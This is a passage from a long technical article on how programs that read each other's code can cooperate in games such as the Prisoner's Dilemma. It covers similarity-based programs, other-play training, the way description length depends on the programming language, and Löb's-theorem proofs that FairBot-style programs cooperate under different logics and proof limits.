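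This kind of tolerance has no agreed definition. Oesterheld says in the interview that "robust program equilibrium", the title of the paper that introduced Grounded FairBot, is not a solution concept in the way Nash equilibrium is. It is also unclear how tolerant a program should be, for instance whether it should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

### Programs that see only how alike they are

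Oesterheld and Treutlein's similarity-based programs make tolerance numerical. The programs receive a single number that measures how different they are, instead of reading each other's code. A mediator might supply this number, or the programs might be able to detect that they came from the same code base.

In the simplest example, each designer submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each program. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first program cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4, and the second cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2.

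If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate and each designer gets 3 points. If one designer lowers their threshold by a small amount d, the gap also widens by d. That designer gains 2d points because their program now defects with probability 2d, but loses 3d because the other program defects with probability d. The net loss is d, so two thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium.

Any other shared threshold t between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, but it gives each designer only 1 + 2t. The best equilibrium is therefore unique, so superrational designers have no tie to break. Small mismatches also do little harm. If one designer submits 1 and the other 0.9, they get 2.5 and 2.9, whereas two CliqueBots that differ by one space get only 1 each.

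The result depends on how the difference is measured. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player more than the other could hold them to. These outcomes can be very unequal, though the measure used to prove this may rate two different programs as alike and two copies as different. They also prove that the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for copies, and gives no further information about a program once the difference is large. Designers therefore still need a common measure, but any measure that meets these conditions will rule out an unequal split.

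The same paper includes an experiment with neural networks in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation scores −1 and full defection −5. The networks took turns learning the best reply to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. In 26 of these, the networks then settled into partial cooperation, and the average over all 28 was −2.77. Some cooperation therefore survived further training, but the networks generally did not reach it without the initial training.

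One reason the paper gives for studying such limited information is that full transparency "can make the problem of equilibrium selection very difficult". In some games, full transparency adds equilibria that are worse for everyone than those of the original game.

### Other-play and its ties

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem, called zero-shot coordination, since 2020. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several firms whose self-driving cars must deal with each other in new situations. The firms can agree on a general method of training but not on the behaviour that results. The usual method, self-play, trains an agent with copies of itself, so it can settle on arbitrary conventions that fail with unfamiliar agents.

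The basic example has ten levers. Two players get 1 point each if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. With no shared labels for the levers, they match one time in ten. If one lever is instead worth only 0.9, agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine better levers and score 1 in training, but agents from separate runs usually pick different ones. Two players who choose at random among the nine expect 0.11. They do much better if both pull the 0.9 lever, which they can coordinate on because there is only one.

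The training method other-play finds this answer by pairing an agent with a partner whose view of the game has been relabelled at random, in any way that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. It maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over the relabellings φ, where J is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies. A policy that depends on arbitrary labels scores badly on this average. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, agents trained by other-play scored higher with independently trained partners than self-play agents did.

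Hu and colleagues argued that designers could do no better than to all use other-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that this holds only if other-play has a single best policy. Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players get 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't. Each sees the other's first choice before the second round. They can only guess in the first round, but if they match, both can then repeat the same lever or both can switch, an ambiguity Janssen and Goyal had noticed in 1996. Either plan earns 0.5 on average if both players follow it, but if one repeats and the other switches, the average is −0.5. Other-play rates the two plans equally, and in the experiments some training runs learned one plan and some the other.

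Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a shared, randomly generated function, and keeps the one with the highest score. The rule solves the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it, and it came close to the best possible result in two small games. But the designers must agree on the function in advance, which is the kind of arbitrary agreement the research was meant to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter problem, in which designers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

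Later work suggests that small differences in implementation need not matter. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as neural network type, and kept the 11 whose agents played well with their own training partners. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version. This is encouraging for designers who share a method but not their code, although one team made all the versions and tested them in a single game.

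Treutlein and colleagues are more favourable to tie-breaking rules that designers already share without arranging it, such as a bias towards simplicity. In the game with two levers, this bias would favour repeating the lever that worked. Designers choosing between CliqueBots could break their tie the same way if they agreed on which spelling was simplest.

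## The shortest cooperative program and its dependence on the language

A shared bias towards simplicity would help two designers who cannot communicate to coordinate, if both could work out which program is simplest. The usual measure of simplicity is code length. For programs as short as CliqueBot and FairBot, which one is shortest can depend on the programming language, even though a theorem about code length seems to make the choice of language unimportant.

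### Description length and the invariance theorem

The description length of an object, usually called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced the idea independently in the 1960s. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Chaitin in randomness.

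A program has an output only on some particular machine, so the definition has to name one. Write |p| for the length of program p in bits, and U for the reference machine. Then

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

The reference machine must be universal, meaning it can imitate any other computer after reading a suitable piece of code. A general-purpose programming language counts as such a machine.

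Designers care about how a program responds to its input, so they need a version of the definition that applies to behaviour. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives one. Machine U emulates computer V if there is some code x such that U, after reading x, treats all further input exactly as V would. K_U(V) is the length of the shortest such code. In a program game, V could be a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and returns an action.

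The invariance theorem limits how far two universal machines U and V can disagree:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Take the shortest program that makes V output x. It has K_V(x) bits.
2. Put in front of it the shortest code that makes U emulate V. This translator has K_U(V) bits, whatever x is.
3. U reads the translator, behaves like V from then on, and outputs x. So U has a program for x of the combined length, and its shortest program cannot be longer.

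Swapping U and V gives a bound in the other direction, with a translator that may have a different length. Neither translator matters much for large objects. A translator of 1,000 bits changes the description length of a billion-bit file by at most a millionth of the file's size.

### Why a constant is too much

Cooperative programs are short, and designers need to know their order by length. This order is harder to preserve between machines than approximate length. Suppose program A is shorter than program B on machine V. Applying the theorem once in each direction shows that A is certain to be shorter on U only if it is shorter on V by more than K_U(V) + K_V(U), the combined length of the two translators.

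In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) worked out this constant for two very small languages. Lambda calculus has only two operations, defining a function and applying it. Combinatory logic builds everything from two fixed functions called S and K. A 130-bit translator is enough to run combinatory logic programs in lambda calculus, and a 617-bit translator is enough for the reverse. So a program that is shorter than another in one language is sure to be shorter in the other only if the difference is more than 747 bits. Whole programs in lambda calculus can be much shorter than that. *Binary Lambda Calculus*, an introduction to Tromp's language, includes a 167-bit program that generates the prime numbers.

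*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* points out that reasonable machines have translators of reasonable size. A translator of a few hundred bits matters little when compressing a library, but it can be longer than any of the programs a designer is considering.

The theorem does not say that the order will change, only that it may. A small example is enough to show that it does.

### Three small languages

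Three example languages share the following words. Each word counts as one token and takes a fixed number of arguments, so programs need no brackets.

```
C   D             the two actions
me   you          this program's text, the opponent's text
if a b c          b if a is true, otherwise c
flip              true with probability ε
head t   tail t   the first word of a text, the rest of it
empty t           true if no words are left
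is a b            true if a and b are the same word
def               names a function, which may call itself
```

The head of an empty text is a blank, which matches only another blank. Each language also has one word of its own. In the equality language, `same a b` is true if texts a and b are identical. In the prover language, `proves a b` is true if PA proves, within a fixed proof budget, that program a cooperates with program b. In the simulator language, `run a b` returns the action that a outputs when given b.

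Each language makes one cooperator very short:

```
CliqueBot, equality language:           if same you me C D
FairBot, prover language:               if proves you me C D
Grounded FairBot, simulator language:   if flip C run you me
```

All three have six tokens. The other two languages have no `same`, so there CliqueBot has to compare the texts word by word:

```
def match a b
  if is head a head b
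    if empty a C match tail a tail b
    D
match you me
```

This version has 23 tokens. In languages that lack `run`, Grounded FairBot needs an interpreter with a rule for every word in the language. In languages that lack `proves`, FairBot needs a proof search that includes the axioms of arithmetic and a description in arithmetic of how programs run. Suppose the interpreter takes 150 tokens and the proof search takes 400.

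| Tokens needed | Equality language | Prover language | Simulator language |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 6 | 23 | 23 |
| FairBot | 406 | 6 | 406 |
| Grounded FairBot | 156 | 156 | 6 |

Each program is the shortest of the three in one language. The figures of 150 and 400 are guesses, but the same programs would be shortest with any other figures.

Every language has to start from something, so using built-in words is not necessarily unfair, although CliqueBot would easily be the shortest cooperative program without them, at 23 tokens. The word `me`, for example, saves a program from having to reconstruct its own text. Tromp's lambda calculus has no such word, and the self-reproducing program in *Binary Lambda Calculus* takes 132 bits.

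Small changes to a built-in word matter too. If the prover accepted any statement about the two texts, CliqueBot could use it to prove that they are equal, and would need only a few more tokens than FairBot. A comment on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* sketches a Lisp-like language with both an evaluator and a prover. The prover must always halt, and must never return "true" for an expression that evaluates to "false". Lisp can already compare texts, so all three cooperators would be short in such a language, and length would hardly distinguish them.

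### Ties

Even within one language, the shortest program need not be unique. In the equality language, a designer could also write `if same me you C D`. This program also has six tokens and cooperates only with its own text, so it defects against the first version. Requiring the shortest program cuts an unlimited number of spellings to two, but the designers still need another rule, such as alphabetical order, to choose between them.

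The same swap is more dangerous in the prover language. The program `if proves me you C D` is exactly as long as FairBot, and it cooperates if PA proves that it cooperates. Let P be the statement that this program cooperates with its opponent. PA can prove from the code that if P is provable then P is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. With a large enough proof budget, the program therefore cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

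CooperateBot is shorter still, since its entire text is `C`. So designers looking for the shortest program that cooperates with itself must also agree on a condition that rules out the programs they don't want. Requiring programs to be unexploitable also excludes grounded FairBot, but requiring only that two copies be in equilibrium allows it.

### A machine that favours any chosen program

The three languages each have a built-in word that a programmer might plausibly want. Nothing in the theory requires this. Müller gives a general recipe for making any object as short as possible. Take an ordinary universal machine U and a favourite program B, and build a new machine that begins by reading one bit:

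- If the bit is 0, the new machine behaves like B on the rest of its input.
- If the bit is 1, it behaves like U on the rest of its input.

On the new machine, B is one bit long. Everything else is at most one bit longer than it was on U, so the new machine is still universal and the invariance theorem applies to it. Müller's own example is a string of a million random bits, which almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits on an ordinary machine but has a one-bit description on the altered machine.

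A designer could therefore pick a machine on which PrudentBot is the simplest cooperator, or one on which ExtortionBot is. Most people would call such machines contrived, but Müller observes that the theory treats all universal computers equally and offers no obvious way to identify the contrived ones.

### What designers cannot compute

Even if the designers agree on a machine, they can't calculate description lengths in general, for a reason related to Berry's paradox. Bédard illustrates the paradox with the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which describes that number in nineteen syllables. Similarly, if a program could compute description lengths, a slightly longer one could find and print the first text whose description length exceeds a million bits. This second program would need only a fixed amount of code and the number one million,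 which fits in 20 bits. It would therefore describe the text in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Designers can still find shorter and shorter programs, but in general they cannot tell when they have found the shortest one. For example, in 2006 the universal machine for Tromp's language, written in the language itself, took 236 bits. The version in Tromp (2026), in *Nesting interpreters*, takes 196. If two designers each submitted the shortest version of some program they knew of, and one had missed an improvement, their texts would not match.

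This obstacle is less serious for very small programs. Tromp confirmed by exhaustive computer search that the smallest fixpoint combinator, a standard device for recursion, takes 35 bits in combinatory logic. Chaitin's course *The Limits of Mathematics* shows that, in a version of Lisp he designed, a formal system of complexity N cannot prove that any particular object has complexity above N + 4872. Cooperators of a few hundred bits are far below that limit, so this theorem does not rule out a proof that one of them is the shortest.

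The other obstacle is that no general procedure can tell whether a program qualifies, that is, whether it is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. To see why, suppose that a program that never halts counts as defecting. For any program Q, we can build a test program that runs Q to the end, ignores the result, and then behaves like CliqueBot, cooperating only with an exact copy of the whole test program.

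- If Q halts, the test program is unexploitable and cooperates with itself.
- If Q runs forever, the test program never cooperates with anyone, including itself.

A procedure that recognised the qualifying programs would therefore also determine whether Q halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every Q.

This rules out the most straightforward plan, which is to go through all programs in order of length and submit the first one that qualifies. Designers could instead look for the shortest program that can be proved to qualify by a proof under a set length. A computer could carry out this search, but the result depends on the formal system and the proof limit as well as the language, so the designers have two more things to agree on.

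### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were clearly the most natural, designers could use it without discussion. Several researchers have looked for such a machine, or for machines so small that the choice would matter less.

The oldest approach is to look for the smallest universal Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of rules with one entry for each combination of internal state and symbol. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) traces the search to a question Claude Shannon asked in 1956. In the early 1960s Marvin Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe competed to find the smallest machine, and in 1962 Minsky found one with seven states and four symbols.

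The search has produced a list of machines rather than a single smallest one, because a machine can use fewer states if it uses more symbols. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (Yokoyama, 2026) gives the best known combinations, which include 2 states and 18 symbols, 3 and 9, 4 and 6, 5 and 5, 6 and 4, 9 and 3, and 15 and 2. If size is the number of states times the number of symbols, the machines with 4 and 6 and with 6 and 4 tie for smallest at 24.

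The size of the smallest known universal machine also depends on which kinds of machine are allowed. Neary and Woods describe "weakly universal" machines, which start with a repeating pattern on the tape instead of blanks. The smallest known have 2 states and 4 symbols, 3 states and 3 symbols, or 6 states and 2 symbols. Yokoyama studies reversible machines, in which every configuration has at most one possible predecessor, and finds nine new universal ones, ranging from 3 states and 600 symbols to 85 states and 2 symbols. Yokoyama also proves that no reversible machine with two states is universal, but does not claim that any of the nine is the smallest of its kind.

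A small machine does not guarantee short programs, either. Tromp measures a language by the length of its interpreter written in that same language, which is closer to what designers need. The physicist Roger Penrose published a universal Turing machine whose encoding takes 5,495 bits. A Brainfuck interpreter written in Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions, takes 1,269 bits. The interpreter in Tromp's 2006 paper takes 210 bits. In the paper's compact encoding of lambda calculus, 00 starts a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s followed by a 0 stands for a variable. Variables have numbers instead of names, so two programs that differ only in variable names have the same code, which removes one source of incompatibility between CliqueBots.

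Tromp's binary lambda calculus is probably the best candidate for a natural language of this kind, but it has rivals. In *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT*, Stay discusses Iota, which has a single built-in function, and proposes Keraia, another binary form of lambda calculus. Chaitin's definition requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, and Stay makes the technical objection that Tromp's language does not meet this requirement in the standard way.

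Tromp's newer work also gives a reason to prefer combinatory logic. When Tromp ran lambda calculus interpreters inside one another, each extra layer multiplied the number of steps by between 11 and 15. With combinatory logic interpreters, each layer only added roughly 40,000 to 60,000 steps. Lambda calculus has the shorter interpreter, but the number of steps grows more slowly with each layer in combinatory logic, and both properties seem like natural reasons to prefer a language.

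Müller tried to measure how natural each computer is without choosing a reference machine. A universal computer that has read one bit behaves like some other computer on the rest of its input. If the bits are random, this produces a random walk from computer to computer, which Müller confines to the universal ones. An ordinary machine should need a long and specific string of bits to emulate a contrived one, so the walk should rarely visit contrived machines. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer, that share would measure how natural the computer is.

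No such stable shares exist. Müller constructed an endless series of universal computers in which the i-th passes control to the next with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. A walk that enters at the first computer has about a 29% chance of continuing along the series forever. Müller compares the series to a computer virus.

The method works for some restricted sets of computers, but somebody has to choose the set. Müller proves that the choice can't be unique, because systematically renaming the outputs of all the computers in a suitable set gives another equally suitable set. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason. The argument is persuasive against a purely mathematical solution, but it doesn't apply to people who already share a convention about what the outputs mean, as designers do when the rules of the game fix the codes for cooperating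 and defecting.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call Müller's attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful". They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that gives more weight to simpler environments and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A bad reference machine causes only a limited number of errors when an agent predicts a sequence, but it can do permanent damage when the agent has to act. Leike and Hutter show that, for any computable way of behaving, some universal machine makes AIXI behave that way as long as AIXI expects more than a tiny reward ε from doing so. On that machine, the simple environments punish any deviation forever, so the agent never experiments and never finds out that it is wrong. A designer who submits a single program has no chance to correct a bad choice either.

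Leike and Hutter also consider a test Hutter had suggested, which accepts only universal Turing machines (UTMs) that have short translators to and from a trusted one. Their bad machine can do surprisingly well on this test. With ε at one in a thousand, it needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the behaviour the bad machine enforces is simple. The test also needs a trusted machine to begin with, so they say it "just pushes the choice of the UTM to the reference machine".

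In practice, researchers pick a machine arbitrarily. *Law without law* (2017) describes how the field uses the invariance theorem to justify this, and then makes an arbitrary choice itself. Such a choice is sensible when constants don't matter.

### Agreeing on the language

Designers who want to use the shortest program must first choose the same language, which is another coordination game. Choosing the simplest language doesn't help, because measuring simplicity also requires a language. Every universal machine U is the simplest when measured in its own language, because U needs no code to emulate itself, so K_U(U) = 0.

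The best reply is that a convention can end the regress. There are infinitely many possible languages, but programmers know only a few of them well, and a game's organisers may require one. Two designers who both think first of Python have already solved the problem of choosing a language, even if Python is not the best one. Designers can therefore use salience to choose the language and simplicity to choose a program within it.

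Researchers studying program games have not settled on a language. Howard wrote the self-recognising program in BASIC, Oesterheld has published a version of grounded FairBot in a dialect of Lisp, and Barasz and colleagues defined FairBot with a formula of provability logic, which has its own measures of simplicity.

The loss from a mismatch of languages depends on which cooperative programs are shortest in each language. Suppose each designer picks one of the three small languages at random and submits its six-token cooperator, with any ties already broken. If both pick the same language, they get 3 each. They also get 3 each if one picks the prover language and the other the simulator language, because, as Oesterheld proved, FairBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Only a mismatch that involves the equality language leads to defection. Five of the nine combinations end in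 cooperation, and each designer expects about 2.11 points. If the three languages' programs had all been incompatible with one another, the figure would be 1.67.

### Length given a shared text

Designers usually share more than a language. They may have read the same papers or have access to the same code library. Conditional description length takes this into account. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines it as

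K(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x },

the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can also read y. If y is a paper that prints FairBot in full, a program can produce FairBot by copying the right lines, and the description only has to say which lines those are. Stay makes a similar point about messages, whose length depends on a dictionary that the sender and receiver have agreed on.

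A shared text can also shorten the translators. If y contains an interpreter for V, then U can emulate V with a short instruction to use it, and every description length given y will be nearly the same on both machines. This is a better answer to the problem of the constant than any of the proposed natural machines, as long as both designers have the same text.

Measuring a program's length relative to a shared text makes everything in that text short to describe. Suppose the designers share a library that contains an equality test, a prover and a simulator. CliqueBot, FairBot and grounded FairBot then each take about six tokens, and the large differences in their lengths disappear. If the library contains the finished programs, naming any one of eight takes three bits. Conditional length distinguishes the programs in the text from those outside it, but it may do little to distinguish the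 programs in the text from each other.

The numbering of the programs can break the tie. *Binary Lambda Calculus* uses a code that gives smaller numbers shorter codewords. The first program in the library takes one bit, the second takes two, the third and fourth take four each, and the next four take seven each. The simplest program is then whichever comes first in the library.

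## Proof-based cooperation between programs with different logics and proof limits

Two designers who each write a FairBot can use different languages and libraries. Their programs cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems and stop at different proof lengths, provided that the systems overlap enough and neither program stops too soon.

### Two FairBots written separately

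Call the programs F₁ and F₂. Let A be the statement that F₁ cooperates with F₂, and B the statement that F₂ cooperates with F₁. Suppose that both programs search for proofs in PA. Barasz and colleagues prove that they cooperate in five steps, where ∧ means "and":

1. F₁ cooperates if it finds a proof of B, and F₂ cooperates if it finds a proof of A. PA can confirm this from the code, so it proves □B → A and □A → B.
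2. PA therefore proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of A ∧ B can easily turn it into a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument depends only on the rule each program follows, so the designers can use different variable names or programming languages.

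The surprising step is Löb's theorem. Its proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine reproduces its own text. Let P be A ∧ B, and let Ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P".

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. The two together give a proof of P. So □Ψ → □P.
2. The FairBot argument gave □P → P, so □Ψ → P.
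3. This is what Ψ states, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. PA can therefore prove □Ψ as well, and from □Ψ → P it gets P.

Two FairBots cooperate because, as Barasz and colleagues explain, both programs search for a proof of cooperation. Mutual defection can seem equally consistent, since each program would have correctly found no such proof, but PA cannot prove that both will defect. To do so, it would have to show that no proof of cooperation exists, and therefore that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything.

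CupodBot searches for a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates unless it finds one. Two CupodBots with ample proof budgets defect against each other, even though their rule looks more cooperative than FairBot's. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show this in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, using the same kind of argument that shows two FairBots cooperate.

Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty what FairBot does against itself. After five minutes' discussion, around 95% wrongly predicted that the proof search would fail and the program would defect. A designer who makes the same mistake has no reason to submit FairBot, so the theorem helps only designers who know it or can work it out.

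### Different formal systems

If F₁ searches for proofs in a system S₁ and F₂ searches in a system S₂, the code now gives □₁B → A and □₂A → B, where □₁ and □₂ denote provability in S₁ and S₂. The argument cannot proceed because the two boxes refer to provability in different systems.

Barasz and colleagues get round this with a third system S, which neither program needs to search. It must meet three conditions:

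- Löb's theorem holds in S.
- S₁ and S₂ can each prove everything that S proves.
- S can prove that this is so.

By the third condition, S proves □B → □₁B, where □ now means provability in S. Together with □₁B → A, this gives □B → A. Similarly, S proves □A → B. The original argument started from these two lines, so S proves A ∧ B. By the second condition, S₁ and S₂ also prove it, so both searches succeed.

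The designers can even use systems that contradict each other. Suppose one uses PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is the second system, because otherwise PA could prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. Although no consistent system includes both sets of axioms, PA can verify that each system is PA plus one axiom, so PA serves as the shared base and the two FairBots cooperate.

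The false axiom lets some other opponents exploit FairBot. One such opponent searches PA for a contradiction and cooperates only if it finds one. It never finds one and runs forever, which counts as defecting under the rule Oesterheld allows. A FairBot with the false axiom can prove in a few lines that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0, while the opponent gets 4. FairBot is unexploitable only if its proof system proves nothing false about its opponent.

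This kind of exploitation requires an opponent that never halts. If an opponent halts and defects, PA can prove the defection by following the computation step by step, so a consistent system that includes PA can't also prove that the opponent cooperates. If the rules require all programs to halt, then any consistent extension of PA is safe, even one with false axioms.

Designers can therefore disagree about the foundations of mathematics as long as they share a common core. PA is an obvious choice, because stronger systems such as set theory include it.

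### Limits on proof length

A FairBot that actually runs can only search for proofs up to some length, so the argument above does not automatically apply to it. The program might have room for the first four steps but not for the conclusion. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for this limit, later published as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019). Logicians had already studied proofs of limited length, but according to Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, their results did not quite apply because these programs refer to the lengths of proofs about themselves.

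In the case that matters here, P[k] is a statement about a budget k, such as "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". Suppose the system can prove, for all k above some number, that

□ₖP[k] → P[k].

Then there is a threshold above which the system proves P[k] for every k, in a single general proof.

The budget is sufficient because one proof establishes the general statement. To apply it to a particular budget k, a program only has to write that number into the proof, which takes about log k symbols. If the general proof takes a million symbols and writing in the number takes 10 log₂ k more, a budget of 1,000,200 symbols is enough. Doubling the budget makes the required proof only ten symbols longer, so once a budget is large enough, every larger one is too.

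"Large enough" means above a threshold that is known to exist but that nobody has computed for two FairBots. Critch and colleagues illustrate the scale with CupodBot playing against DefectBot. With a budget of 10 characters, CupodBot cannot fit a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. A budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough in any reasonable proof language. FairBot defects when its budget is too small, which is a safer mistake than CupodBot's, but it then defects even against CooperateBot.

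Critch's cooperation theorem applies even if the two designers choose different proof limits m and n, as long as both are above the threshold. If only one limit is above it, the program with the lower limit finds no proof and defects. The other program can't prove that its opponent cooperates, because that is false, so it defects too, and each designer gets 1.

Proofs about opponents with longer programs need to be longer, because a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and that statement has to identify the opponent. Critch therefore lets a FairBot search longer proofs when the opponent's source code is longer. If the opponent uses another programming language, the proof must also describe how that language works. This adds a constant to the proof's length, much like the translator in the invariance theorem. An unknown constant can change which of two programs is shorter,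 but it causes less trouble in proofs because a designer can allow for it by setting a generous limit on proof length.

Designers can therefore choose the largest proof limit they can run without knowing each other's choice. If each independently has a 90% chance of exceeding the threshold, two FairBot designers can each expect 1 + 2 × 0.9², or 2.62 points.

The difficulty is the amount of computation that proof search requires. A program that looks for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of 1,000 characters. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept.

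Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds regardless of the order in which the programs search for proofs. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a FairBot with a well-guided search could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer. But a stored proof works only for opponents that resemble the one it was written for, so designers who want speed must again agree on some details. FairBot also defects against cooperative opponents whose code is too complicated for it to analyse within its proof limit.

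### Why PrudentBot needs a stronger system

PrudentBot uses PA+1 for its second test because PA cannot show that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so FairBot could find a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. In that case, PA would prove everything and FairBot would cooperate with everyone. PA+1 rules this out by assuming that PA is consistent.

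The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA can prove that these PA+1 proofs exist, and therefore that the second test succeeds. Only the first test remains, so the Löb argument for two FairBots applies to PrudentBot against FairBot and against its own copy. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot would defect against its own copy.

PrudentBot is therefore less tolerant of different logics than FairBot is. Suppose the opponent is a FairBot that searches in PA+1. To show that this search fails, PrudentBot would need a proof in PA+1 that PA+1 is consistent. No such proof exists unless PA+1 is inconsistent, so both programs defect.

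Barasz and colleagues offer a remedy. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot can use a system much higher in this series for its second test, which lets it cooperate with more opponents without becoming less safe. FairBot's designer can help by having FairBot search for proofs in plain PA. Each designer can follow this advice independently, but the advice is different for each program, so a designer has to know it in advance.

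### Results checked by computer

Reasoning about such programs by hand is unreliable. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough proof limit, it defects against every opponent. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement it tests, because the "if" part would be false, and so DIMCID would defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

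Duclaux and colleagues stated and proved their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but a reader needs to check only ten definitions to trust the results. The formal system is PA with two added symbols, one for each of the actions C and D, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

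Critch and colleagues had conjectured that FairBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. The obstacle was that ordinary proof systems may treat C and D differently. The new system removes it:

1. Exchange C and D throughout a valid proof. The result is a valid proof of the exchanged statement, and it has the same length.
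2. Exchange C and D in both programs, including the statements they search for. Each search still succeeds or fails as before, so both programs now take the opposite action.
3. This exchange turns FairBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into FairBot. It is the same match with the players in each other's places, so the two programs must take opposite actions.
4. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. So FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

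Whenever CupodBot and FairBot have the same budget, CupodBot's designer gets 0 and FairBot's designer gets 4. A designer who chooses CupodBot because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt therefore does badly against FairBot, and gets only 1 against another CupodBot.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible matches among twelve programs, including each program's match against a copy of itself. The other nine outcomes depend on an open question in logic. In each, a program has to prove something that is true only because another program's proof search fails.

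CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot its search fails, so it cooperates. To prove this within its budget k, FairBot must prove that a search with the same budget fails, which is not always possible. For example, suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof, within budget k, that it defects against its own copy, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program therefore defects against its copy, but no proof within budget k shows that it does.

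How much longer such proofs must be depends on the length of consistency proofs. For any number n, a system such as PA can prove that none of its own proofs of at most n symbols derives a contradiction. Although there are exponentially many candidate proofs to rule out, Pavel Pudlák found a proof of this statement whose length is only polynomial in n. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that any such proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives both bounds. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Pudlák notes that some systems need only a number of symbols proportional to n, but the result covers systems with finitely many axioms, and PA has infinitely many.

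The results of the nine matches depend on whether about n symbols are enough for FairBot to find its proof. If they are not, FairBot defects against CupodTrollBot and gets 4. If they are, both programs cooperate and each gets 3. Duclaux and colleagues therefore calculate equilibria and population dynamics under both assumptions.

The question matters more for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that runs both tests in the same system with the same budget. If certifying a failed search would exceed that budget, this PrudentBot defects against FairBot and its own copy, and each designer gets 1. If the certification fits within the budget, it cooperates with both.

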